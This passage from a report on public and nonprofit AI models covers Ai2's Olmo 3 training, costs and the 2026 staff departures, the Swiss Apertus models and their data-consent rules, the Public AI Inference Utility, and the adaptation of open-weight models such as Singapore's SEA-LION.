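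OpenAI also did not try every source of money. In July 2017 Brockman sent Musk a three-stage plan: a nonprofit until the end of that year, then a for-profit company, and finally a "government project", with question marks in place of a date. Governments can spend billions without asking for shares, but OpenAI never reached the third stage.

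## Ai2 and Olmo: a research nonprofit that publishes everything

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle laboratory with about 200 employees, has remained a nonprofit and gets part of its money from the US government. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, started it in 2014, and he and later his estate were its main funders. Ai2 has spun off companies, including one that Apple bought in 2020 for an estimated $200 million, according to GeekWire, but it has not turned its own research into a business.

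Ai2 calls its language models Olmo, short for "open language model", and publishes their training data, code and records along with the weights. *OLMo* (2024), the paper on the first model, presents it as a framework for studying how language models work. Anyone can chat with Olmo on Ai2's Playground website, but Ai2 treats the site as a demonstration and has never tried to build a rival to ChatGPT. Olmo still shows how good a model a well-funded nonprofit can train, though Ai2 has found it hard to keep the people who train it.

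### How Ai2 trained Olmo 3

Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues explain in *Olmo 3* (2025) that the developers gathered about 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text from web pages, computer code and academic papers, and selected 5.9 trillion for pretraining, repeating some of the best documents.

To decide what to include, they trained small models on different data, because trials at full size would have cost too much. Small models get nearly all hard mathematics and programming questions wrong, so their test scores can't show which data is better. The developers instead measured the probability that each small model gave to the correct answer:

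bits per byte = −log₂ *p*(correct answer) ÷ length of the answer in bytes

This number falls as the correct answer becomes more probable, even if the model would still get the answer wrong. It lets a lab with limited compute compare data long before a model can solve the problems.

The 32-billion-parameter model then went through six stages.

| Stage | Material | Chips and time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, papers and code | 512 chips for 9.5 days, then 1,024 for 35 days |
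| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, code and worked reasoning | two runs on 512 chips each, 1.5 days |
| Long documents | 100 billion tokens, including long academic papers | 1,024 chips, 1 day |
| Imitation | example answers with the reasoning written out | four runs on 256 chips each, 2 days with testing |
| Comparison | pairs of better and worse answers | 64 chips per run, several days |
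| Reinforcement | problems in mathematics, code, following instructions and chat | about 5 days |

Pretraining took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP (estimated at 6 FLOP per parameter per token), a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. The developers ran midtraining twice in parallel and merged the two resulting models. Training on long documents let Olmo 3 handle up to 65,000 tokens at once, or roughly 49,000 words. The four imitation runs differed in how much each step changed the weights, and the developers then tested and merged the resulting models.

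Ai2 published the text it used at every stage of training, the larger collections it selected that text from, the code, the training logs, and copies of the model saved along the way. It also released a sample of 150 billion tokens for people with less compute. A researcher can therefore take the model as it was before midtraining, run midtraining with different data, and see what changes.

Still, some of Olmo 3's abilities come from closed models. Its developers distilled the main post-training recipes from leading open and closed models, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*. Ai2 can publish the answers it collected from a closed model, but not how that model was trained.

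The whole process took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Ai2's *Olmo 3* reports that the reinforcement stage continued after the release for another 21 days on 224 chips. At the same price, that would cost about $226,000. The resulting model, Olmo 3.1 Think, gained more than 20 points on one test of following instructions.

The $2.75 million excludes the research that produced the recipe, most of which Ai2 did on smaller models. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work can take up 82 percent of a training effort. If that was true of Olmo 3, the total was about $15 million before salaries. The final model's 18 percent share is between those that Denain and Wu found at Z.ai and MiniMax, so Ai2 doesn't seem to have found a way to avoid experiments either.

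### How good Olmo 3 was, and is now

Ai2 compared Olmo 3.1 Think with open-weight models of similar size, including Alibaba's Qwen 3, Google's Gemma 3, and a version of DeepSeek's R1.

| Test (percent) | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B | Gemma 3 27B | DeepSeek R1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 78.1 | 70.9 | 22.9 | 56.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 83.3 | 90.2 | 39.0 | 79.5 |
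| Following instructions (IFBench) | 68.1 | 37.3 | 31.3 | 23.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.4 | 88.8 | 74.6 | 88.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.5 | 67.3 | 45.0 | 61.8 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 69.1 | 75.6 | 65.5 | 26.2 |

Olmo 3.1 beat Qwen 3 on seven of the 16 tests that Ettinger and colleagues list and lost on the other nine. That is impressive for a nonprofit, especially since Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on about six times as many tokens. Ai2's previous 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.9 percent on the same mathematics test, mostly because Ai2 hadn't trained it to reason at length. Gemma 3 doesn't reason at length either, so its low mathematics score is a poor measure of its quality as a chatbot.

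Ai2 ran these tests itself, and Olmo 3.1's largest lead is on IFBench, which Ai2 researchers created. It was weaker on science and general chat, which matter more for a general assistant. A close competitor among fully open models, the 70-billion-parameter K2-V2 from the LLM360 project, scored higher on science and lower on mathematics.

The best closed models were already well ahead when Olmo 3 came out. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released two days earlier, scored 95 percent on AIME 2025 without tools. Since then companies have released several generations of stronger models, while Ai2's best general language model is still Olmo 3.1. Qwen 3 came out in April 2025, so Olmo 3.1 was about eight months behind Alibaba's model of the same size at release. A project that used Olmo 3.1 today would offer roughly the quality that Alibaba gave away about 19 months ago.

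Olmo 3.1 is also fairly expensive to run for its quality. It uses all 32 billion of its parameters for every token, while DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion, so the two need similar amounts of calculation per answer, although V3 needs much more memory.

### The departures of 2026

Ai2 announced on March 12, 2026 that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving after more than two and a half years. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research on the largest models, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf called the cost of such work "extraordinary" and said the board had to consider whether matching that spending was the best use of charitable money. Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2, became interim chief executive.

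Hilf was surely right about the largest models. Ai2's main funder, the Fund for Science and Technology, has $3.1 billion, which would have covered about four weeks of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. But Olmo 3 was a medium-sized model. If it cost about $15 million, Ai2 could make a similar one every year for a small fraction of the fund's money, so the cost of competing at the frontier is not by itself a reason to stop making models of this size.

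Later in March, Farhadi joined Microsoft's Superintelligence team, along with Ai2's former chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, and two research leaders, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna. Hajishirzi had co-led Olmo, and Krishna had led Molmo, Ai2's family of models that work with images. GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* also reported that the Fund for Science and Technology, which had given Ai2 an overall annual budget, would now consider individual proposals instead. People familiar with the matter expected the fund to favor practical uses of AI over building open models. A spokesperson said that Ai2's mission had not changed and that the fund was still working out its program strategies.

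An annual budget lets a laboratory hire people for a project that may take two years and fail. When the laboratory has to submit proposals instead, the funder judges each project in advance, and a language model is harder to justify than a disease-tracking tool to a foundation interested in health and the environment. The fund came from a single donor's fortune and had supported Ai2's work generously, but a change in its procedures was enough to put that work in doubt. Ai2's programs for 2026 were fully funded, so it had time to adjust.

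By May at least ten former Ai2 employees were at Microsoft, including what GeekWire called the core of the Olmo effort. Six of the newly reported hires are among the 30 core contributors to Olmo 3, which leaves most of that team. Ai2 had also lost a project leader and its chief executive, both senior authors of the Olmo 3 paper. Microsoft could offer these researchers much more computing power, and it gained people experienced in training good models cheaply. Ai2 described the losses as "a small number of departures" and said its mission had not changed.

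Nathan Lambert, who had organized much of Olmo's post-training, also left in 2026. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he admits that Olmo was far from the frontier, even compared with models of its own size. He argues that it mattered as research infrastructure, because publishing a working recipe let hundreds of other researchers investigate interesting questions about training that Ai2 could never cover alone. He urges Ai2 to remain ambitious and keep trying to influence the most advanced work, because the public needs scientists who can explain AI without working for the companies that sell it.

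The essay also describes how the institute fell behind. In 2024 Lambert's team built Tülu 3, a post-training recipe that it tested on Meta's Llama 3 to try to beat Meta's own version. The paper named the method of training a model with software that checks its answers "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Companies soon used this method to build models that reason at length, and Lambert says Ai2 reacted too slowly even though it had been doing similar work. Ai2 had hoped to release Olmo 3 by June or July 2025. Lambert now thinks fully open post-training recipes are about as far behind as they have ever been, and "falling further behind".

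After this, it was unclear whether Ai2 would keep training language models from scratch or mostly adapt models that companies published. Hilf had said in March that work on Olmo would continue, and in May Clark included open models in the institute's plans, alongside scientific discovery, robotics and environmental science. But the main funder's reported preferences made adapting companies' models seem more likely. That would save money and probably give scientists a stronger tool. It would also end the part of Ai2's work that others can't easily replace, because outsiders can't trace what a model learned to training data that its developer keeps secret.

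### Smaller models and larger plans

Ai2 has continued to train models from scratch, though the new ones are small. On November 30, 2026, it released Olmicro, five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The smallest takes about a day to pretrain on eight Nvidia B300 chips, and the largest about a week on 128, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*. Training the largest on 5.27 trillion tokens took about 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, a twelfth of what pretraining Olmo 3 took.

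Olmicro is for research and is not suited to use as a general assistant. Ai2 saved 1,707 copies during training so that researchers can see when an ability appears. A trend line through the results of the four smaller models predicted the largest model's average test score to within 0.3 points. Such predictions could help a laboratory avoid expensive mistakes if they also hold for much larger models.

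A day later Ai2 released DR Tulu 2, an agent with 4 billion parameters that searches for documents and writes research reports. Such agents usually train on the live web through paid search services, and one training run can involve about 10 million searches. Ai2 instead collected web pages in advance and let the agent search those. In one comparison, this reduced search fees from $4,548 to $17.52 and the average wait for results from 186 seconds to 0.8. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* reports the best results of any open research agent on nine of ten tests. DR Tulu 2 beat an agent built on a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model by more than eight points on average.

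So a nonprofit can still lead in a narrow area with a small model and a good idea, and the savings would help any public project that wants to train a search agent. But DR Tulu 2 does only one job, and Ai2 compared it mainly with other open systems.

Ai2 seems to be preparing a larger model. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes training software, released on October 1, for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Ai2 designed it for models up to the trillion-parameter range and says it is one of the main systems behind the next generation of Olmo. To build such a model, Ai2 would still have to find the chips and the money for long experiments.

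Only two of the nine items that Ai2 posted between August and November 2026 were mainly about building language models. The rest covered subjects such as satellite images, cancer research and robots. In November, Google agreed to give Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a Google weather model into an open tool for climate projections, as Bishop (2026) reports in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model*. That is more than the computing cost of Olmo 3's final training, but Ai2 has to spend it on climate work.

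### What $152 million buys

Ai2's largest source of money for open models is a five-year project worth $152 million. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds basic research, is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million, according to Ai2 (2025). The project, Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science, is meant to give American scientists open models and tools for their research. Noah Smith of Ai2 and the University of Washington leads it, with partners at that university and three others in Hawaii, New Hampshire and New Mexico. The cloud company Cirrascale runs the hardware.

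The new cluster of B300 chips began operating in May 2026. Olmicro's training time gives a rough idea of what such a cluster can do. Suppose half of the $152 million went on chips, at $60,000 each including servers and networking. That would buy about 1,250, and if they worked as efficiently as they did for Olmicro, they would need the following times for pretraining:

| Model | Compute | Time on 1,250 chips |
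|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9 days |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 weeks |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | over 11 years |

The number of chips is an assumption, and large models rarely train as efficiently as small ones. But even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of three, the cluster could train a model as large as the open-weight ones that made DeepSeek famous, but not a frontier model. The cluster also has to serve many experiments at once. Averaged over five years, the project provides about $30 million a year. Z.ai and MiniMax each spent far more than that on research compute alone, and Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure every seven hours in the third quarter of 2026.

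Ai2 argues that its compute achieves more than a company's because others can reuse the results. If exploratory work takes 82 percent of the effort and a company keeps it secret, every competitor has to repeat it. This is a good argument for public funding of open research, but publishing the results does less to close the gap with companies, because they can use them too.

Nvidia's contribution carries less risk than Google's payments to Mozilla. Nvidia has committed the money to a fixed project, and it earns most of its income by selling chips, not by running an assistant. Open models serve its interests because universities and companies that train or run their own models may buy more chips. That interest could change before the project ends or when Ai2 seeks funding for a successor. The NSF depends on the federal budget, so neither funder offers Ai2 permanent security.

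None of these funders is paying for a public assistant. The NSF and Nvidia want tools for science, Google is funding a climate model, and the Fund for Science and Technology reportedly prefers applied work. If Ai2 wanted to run a free chatbot for millions of people, it would need someone else to cover the daily cost.

### Who uses Olmo

Researchers are Olmo's most important users. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes how the team traced the model's ability to reason about social situations back to its training data, and found that writing with a lot of dialogue had an especially large influence. Nobody outside Alibaba could do the same for Qwen 3, because its training data is secret.

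Companies benefit as well. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (2026), Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues at Google pretrained the smaller Olmo 3 again to test their software on Google's own chips. At one point their version appeared better than Ai2's, but tests on text outside the training data showed that a bug in their data software was letting the model memorize its training text. They could recognize the false improvement because Ai2 had published a complete run to compare with. Google now has better evidence that its chips, which compete with Nvidia's, can train such models reliably.

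When Farhadi left, he said Ai2's models and other releases had more than 33 million downloads. That is a large number for a research laboratory, but it can't be compared with ChatGPT's user count, because automated systems often download the same model repeatedly and one download can serve thousands of people.

Nextcloud provides the clearest example of Olmo in an everyday assistant. The German company makes open-source software that lets organizations store files and handle email on their own servers. It includes the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 among the models for its assistant, which can summarize email threads, improve text and answer questions about documents. Olmo 3 earned Nextcloud's highest ethical rating, which requires public training data, open training software and weights that users can run themselves. Its small size also mattered, because many customers don't have powerful graphics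 cards. Germany's federal government and Spain's largest public research organization both use Nextcloud, though their employees don't necessarily use Olmo.

In Ai2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud*, the Nextcloud engineer Marcel Klehr says more customers would probably use AI if a model were both fully open and "equally performant". He would like future versions of Olmo to use tools better and work with more than text. Nextcloud's customers often choose it to depend less on large technology companies, so they should be unusually willing to accept a weaker model in exchange for openness. If even they are waiting for better quality, openness alone is unlikely to persuade the general public.

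## Apertus: a model built by Swiss public universities

The Swiss universities that built Apertus trained it on a supercomputer that the public had already paid for, whereas Ai2 has to persuade funders to pay for its chips. EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, the two federal universities, released the model in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions are both fully open, and the license allows commercial use.

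The best-known forerunner of Apertus is BLOOM, released in July 2022. More than 1,000 researchers, mostly volunteers, worked on it in a collaboration called BigScience, which Hugging Face coordinated. The French government provided time on its Jean Zay supercomputer. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3, and covered 46 human languages. It generally did worse on English tests than GPT-3, which was two years older. ChatGPT appeared four months after BLOOM, and few people ever used BLOOM as an assistant. BigScience was a temporary project, so nobody had the job of building the next version.

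The Swiss partners planned regular updates from the start. CSCS, the Swiss national supercomputing centre, contributed more than 10 million GPU hours (hours of work by one chip) to Apertus and other, more specialized models, according to EPFL's launch announcement, *Apertus*. Swisscom, the country's largest telecoms company, and the board that oversees the federal universities also provided funding.

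### Compute, cost and people

The developers trained the larger model, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. The usual rule for estimating training compute is to multiply parameters by tokens by 6, which gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The technical report *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed estimate of 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Model | Released | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
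|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| Olmo 3 32B | November 2025 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Apertus took twice as much compute to train as the model that made DeepSeek famous. Grok 4 took about 74 times as much as Apertus. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, took about three times as much as Apertus.

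The main run used about 6 million GPU hours, not counting failures, restarts and a slow start. Including those, Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the model would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU hours. At $2 an hour, renting the chips would cost $12 million to $18 million. The universities didn't have to pay this, but at its peak the run occupied 38 percent of the main chips on Alps, the CSCS supercomputer, which kept other scientists from using them. The run's chips consumed about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, roughly a sixtieth of the estimate for Grok 4.

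While training was running, the chips worked at about 31 percent of their theoretical speed, close to DeepSeek's 33 percent. Reaching that speed was hard because Alps also runs weather forecasts and other science. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how other users' jobs slowed down the shared storage, so engineers moved the training data to faster drives. A Linux bug reported and fixed in 2022 was still present on Alps and kept crashing machines. The operating system also filled the chips' memory with cached files, so training jobs ran out of memory.

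The technical report lists about 100 people, including a core team of 17. Only six of those 17 were also in the core team of 23 that built the next version, Apertus 1.5, although the three project leads stayed. Universities are used to this turnover because doctoral students graduate, but a project loses experience each time people leave. New members can also bring experience. Valentina Pyatkin, who joined the core team for 1.5, was the first author of Ai2's paper on the IFBench test.

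The project had little compute left for experiments. The 70-billion-parameter run took up to 60 percent of the 10 million hours CSCS contributed, whereas final runs took only 10 to 23 percent of research compute at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax. The comparison is loose, since the researchers may have had other computing time. But they report that a tight schedule kept them from finding the best learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, and they suspect they set it too low. That would help explain why the large model had a smaller lead over the small one than usual. Before post-training, the large model scored slightly lower than the small one on questions about Switzerland, with 60.2 percent against 62.1.

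The team also tried to speed up training by using less precise numbers in the calculations. This made it 26 percent faster, but after about 300 billion tokens the model's prediction errors rose sharply, and the team had to go back to an earlier saved copy.

### The cost of asking permission

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to say which crawlers, or automated visitors, may collect their pages. Developers who respect these files normally check them only when they collect a page, so a newspaper that blocks AI companies today may still have its old articles in a training set. The Apertus team applied robots.txt files from January 2025 to text collected as far back as 2013. It downloaded the files for the million websites that supplied the most English text and the million that supplied the most text in other languages. If a site blocked AI crawlers, the team removed its pages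 from the older collections too.

Coles and colleagues report that web crawling from CSCS, including these checks of many sites, looked like a cyberattack to outside internet providers. If the providers had blocked the center's addresses, its other scientists would have lost access to services they needed.

The opt-outs removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of those in other languages. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), a companion study from the project, compared models trained with and without the blocked text. At 1.5 billion parameters, the models lost little general knowledge without it, but excluding major publishers made them worse at biomedicine. The study didn't test larger models, and the loss in quality could grow if more sites opt out.

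The team also replaced email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers with markers, but these filters don't catch names or home addresses. In nine languages, it dropped the 5 percent of documents that a classifier rated most toxic. It used only code with permissive licenses and filtered the post-training data by license.

To keep the model from reciting its sources, the developers left about 2 percent of the tokens out of the training penalty:

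average penalty = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token), summed over the *n* tokens that count

The training program uses a fixed calculation on the preceding 50 tokens to choose which tokens to skip. If a passage appears again, the program skips the same tokens, so the model never learns the whole sequence. To test this, the team planted passages from old books in the training data up to 128 times. When given the start of a passage, the finished model wrote a continuation that overlapped with the original no more than with a text it had never seen. The exceptions were famous texts such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. The web has many copies of these with different line breaks, which change the result of the calculation, so the model learns tokens from one copy that were skipped in another. The model reproduced only 22 of 10,672 test passages nearly word for word.

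These rules are stricter than most developers', but they still assume consent unless a site objects. The team kept the text of any site where it couldn't find a robots.txt file. Opt-outs made after January 2025 came too late for the first model, and Apertus 1.5 started from that model's weights. To handle requests to delete personal data, the Swiss AI Initiative promises in its model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, to release updated filters and new weights at least twice a year. It advises users to download them, but nobody can make users do so.

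Publishing the data doesn't automatically make it easy to understand either. European law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. *Apertus v1.5*, an evaluation by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, gave the Apertus summary grades of C and C+, with very low marks for its description of scraped web data.

The team's other big decision was to take about 40 percent of the text from languages other than English. The data covers 1,811 languages, including Romansh, one of Switzerland's four national languages, with only tens of thousands of speakers. Many of these languages have very little text online, so the model can't be equally good at all 1,811.

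### Test results and the first complaints

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared Apertus with fully open models and with models released only as weights, including Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

| Test (percent) | Apertus 70B | Olmo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Similar questions in 15 languages (Global-MMLU) | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
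| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 30.6 | 35.0 | 59.6 | 46.9 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval, ten attempts) | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| Regional knowledge in 44 languages (INCLUDE) | 58.2 | 52.9 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |

Guessing would score 25 percent on the science test, so Apertus scored barely above chance. Both companies' models did better even on questions about Switzerland that the team wrote itself. Apertus did beat Llama at translating Romansh. It scored 44.7 to Llama's 35.6 on a standard measure of overlap with human translations when translating the language's common written form into German.

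Llama 3.3 is a useful comparison because it has as many parameters as Apertus and Meta trained it on about as much text, so the two took similar amounts of compute to train. Llama was 18 points ahead in general knowledge. Before post-training the gap was already about 11 points, though the team scored that test differently. Meta keeps its training data secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from the limits on data, the choice of languages or the learning rate. The opt-outs alone probably explain little of it because they removed so little text.

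Ai2's Olmo 2 used about a sixth of the compute but beat Apertus in English knowledge, science and mathematics, while Apertus did better on tests covering many languages. Apertus probably trails in English partly because it covers so many languages. Ai2 had also trained Olmo 2 on problems with checkable answers, which the Swiss team hadn't yet done.

Within weeks of the launch, some users called Apertus "unusable" and complained that it got basic questions wrong, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* The project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, says it was never meant to rival ChatGPT. In this view, Apertus is a foundation for companies, institutions and researchers to adapt, and the critics judged it as a finished product.

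The launch announcement supports Lavrovsky. It called Apertus a building block for chatbots and other applications and warned that practical use would require additional software. But anyone could chat with it from the first day, and *Switzerland launches transparent ChatGPT alternative* (Allen, 2025) encouraged the comparison that the team rejects. Besides missing features, the complaints also concerned frequent factual errors, which make a model harder to build on. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a company in Ticino that builds products with Apertus, told Swissinfo that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

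Ibrahim (2025), in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*, reports that Apertus, despite its openness, reproduces biases found in large commercial systems. Researchers can at least look for the causes in its training data.

### Apertus 1.5

The team released Apertus 1.5 on July 24, 2026. It made the new models by pretraining the original ones further, on 4 trillion more tokens for the small model and 2 trillion for the large one. This took about 10²⁴ FLOP for both together, less than a sixth of what the original 70-billion-parameter model took. Continuing from existing models is a sensible way for a public project with a fixed share of a supercomputer to add features, but it also keeps some of the old model's weaknesses.

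The new version can take in images and sound, but it still answers only in text. Separate software converts a picture or recording into tokens, which the model processes in the same way as text. A second of audio becomes 40 tokens. The model can handle 262,144 tokens at once, or about 197,000 words, four times as many as before. Users can turn on a thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers.

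*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that thinking raised the small model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points and that both sizes improved on nearly every test. The small model leads fully open models of its size in general and cultural knowledge. It follows instructions better than any other model in the comparison, including those from companies that publish only the weights. On images and sound it is competitive with other fully open models, but specialized models are still better at recognizing details in pictures and transcribing English.

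The large model, which matters more for a general assistant, has made less progress against its rivals. Swissinfo notes that, by the team's own figures, it is still well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. The developers trained Apertus 1.5 to use tools such as web search more reliably, but it can't call tools in thinking mode. This is a serious limitation because an agent usually has to reason about each result before deciding what to look up next.

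Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tried the new version in ZüriCityGPT, a service that answers residents' questions about the city. It gave more useful answers than its predecessor and was more likely to say when it lacked information. But it still lagged behind commercial models in sticking to its sources, Liip's top priority, and the agency hasn't used Apertus for a client. Some mistakes weren't entirely due to the model. It gave a wrong figure for Zurich's population partly because the search software had failed to find the latest source.

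Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leads, said at the release that "Apertus is not about competing with frontier models from private companies" and described the aim as trustworthy AI that organizations of any size can build on. But the same statement, EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), presents the long-term goal as an open alternative to companies' models. These aims are compatible if Apertus competes only for some jobs, such as work with confidential documents, and not for the hardest ones.

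### The Public AI Inference Utility

CSCS could train Apertus but wasn't prepared to run a chatbot for the public around the clock. Supercomputing centers schedule long jobs for researchers, who can wait in a queue. The Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit service, instead offers the public a free Apertus chat website with web search, and an API that lets programmers use the model in their own software.

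According to Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025), the Utility's partners donate time on their computer clusters, and its software sends each question to one of them. The Utility doesn't own a data center. Its website is open source and based on an existing open-source program. By default, Public AI doesn't use people's conversations for training. It also offers SEA-LION, a family of models from Singapore, and wants to serve other countries' public models in the same way.

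Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) reports that partners including Amazon, the Swiss cloud company Exoscale and public computing centers in Switzerland and Australia provided more than 115,000 GPU hours for the launch month. That equals 160 GPUs running continuously, which would cost about $230,000 for the month at $2 per GPU hour. In the first week, Public AI counted more than 15,000 users, 300 developers and 40 volunteers.

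At the start, the Utility had far more donated computing capacity than its 15,000 users needed. Under the assumptions in the earlier serving-cost example, a model of this size would need about 400 chips to serve ten million people asking for five short answers a day. At that rate, the 160 donated chips could serve about four million people, or about 1.3 million if the busiest hour has three times the average traffic. Twenty separate clusters are less efficient than one, but even a tenth of that capacity would have been more than enough.

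Public AI also lacked a secure income. Donors can withdraw their machines, and it hopes that governments and other institutions will eventually pay. It has been considering paid plans and lists advertising as a source of funding, so a nonprofit assistant may still carry ads. In July 2026 it put Apertus 1.5 on the site and let people try the small model without logging in, according to its *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026).

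Swiss users have other ways to use the model. Swisscom sells access to businesses, and CSCS (2026) has announced its own service for Swiss academics. Volunteers and companies can also build assistants on Apertus, as the makers of Alpha Chat have.

### Who uses Apertus

A year after the launch, people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times from Hugging Face. Lavrovsky knew of more than a hundred modified versions and at least 70 places where outside organizations were running the model. As with Olmo, downloads are a poor measure of actual use.

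The clearest success is in the canton of Ticino, where the government has decided to use Apertus to translate administrative documents. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI* reported in March 2026 that the canton's in-house service was using a version adapted for it. The migration office benefits most, since it handles personal papers in many languages and shouldn't send them to an outside company. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy told Swissinfo that the company was "not doing charity" and often prefers Apertus for translation between the national languages.

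Bajour, an online news outlet in Basel, runs Apertus on its own equipment. It uses the model to prepare local political news for a daily newsletter and to search years of records from the cantonal parliament. Reporters can check whether a politician's past statements match later actions, which would otherwise take days. Researchers at EPFL have built a medical model partly on Apertus, and the SEA-LION team in Singapore has adapted it for Southeast Asian languages.

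These users want to translate, search or adapt text, often on their own machines, and none of them needs the strongest model. Like Nextcloud's customers, many have a specific reason to care about openness or confidentiality, so their choices are a poor guide to what the general public would choose.

Some outside organizations are helping to improve the model. Lia Rumantscha, the umbrella organization for Romansh speakers, says its translation system contributed to a clear improvement in Apertus's translations into Romansh, according to the October 2026 article *Lia Rumantscha* on the Swiss media site persoenlich.com. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that Proton, the Swiss privacy company behind the assistant Lumo, has agreed to share feedback that its users volunteer. This feedback gives the universities some of the information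 that companies collect from their own customers.

The team plans to release Apertus 2.0 in 2027. Magnolfi thinks catching up will take new training runs, more compute and more investment. Apertus already uses a large part of the public computing time available for AI, and Lavrovsky acknowledges that people disagree about whether it should. To provide more compute, Switzerland would have to give the project an even larger share, buy more chips, or split the cost with other countries, as the plan for an "Airbus for AI" proposes.

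## Building on models that companies give away

A group that wants to run an assistant can download a model that a company has already trained, adapt it and put it online, instead of training its own, as the Swiss universities did. The best open-weight models are much stronger than Apertus or Olmo, but the operator depends on companies that can stop publishing them at any time.

### From downloaded weights to a working assistant

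Most companies that give away models include versions that have already been through post-training, which an operator can offer to the public almost unchanged. Operators who need something the company neglected, such as a small language or the details of national law, can train the model further, usually by continuing pretraining on relevant text and then training on example conversations. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a common alternative for governments to training from scratch. It costs far less and still leaves them in full control of the adapted weights.

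The cheapest kind of training leaves the original weights alone. A model stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer freezes each matrix *W* and learns a small correction to it:

*W*′ = *W* + *B* × *A*

If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds 67 million numbers. *B* might have 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and *A* might have 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Together they hold about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many as *W*. Training *A* and *B* takes far less memory than training *W*, so a small organization can do it on a few rented chips. LoRA works well for changing an assistant's tone or teaching it a narrow task. Teaching it a language it barely knows usually requires training all the weights for longer.

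The operator then connects the model to a search engine and other tools, adds filters for dangerous requests, and rents or buys machines to run it. Mistakes in setting up the model on those machines can make it perform worse. In 2025 Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, found that some hosting companies' copies of Kimi K2 made many more errors in using tools than its own copy did. Operators therefore need to test the model on the machines that will serve it.

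### Singapore's SEA-LION

AI Singapore, a national research program, has trained models from scratch and adapted foreign ones. Its SEA-LION models are meant for Southeast Asian languages such as Burmese, Khmer and Lao, which many global models cover poorly. In 2023 Singapore announced S$70 million (about US$52 million) for a national program that includes SEA-LION.

The team trained the first version itself. The larger of its two models had 7 billion parameters and took 22 days to train on 256 chips. In 2024 the team began building on foreign models instead, first Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2, then Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.

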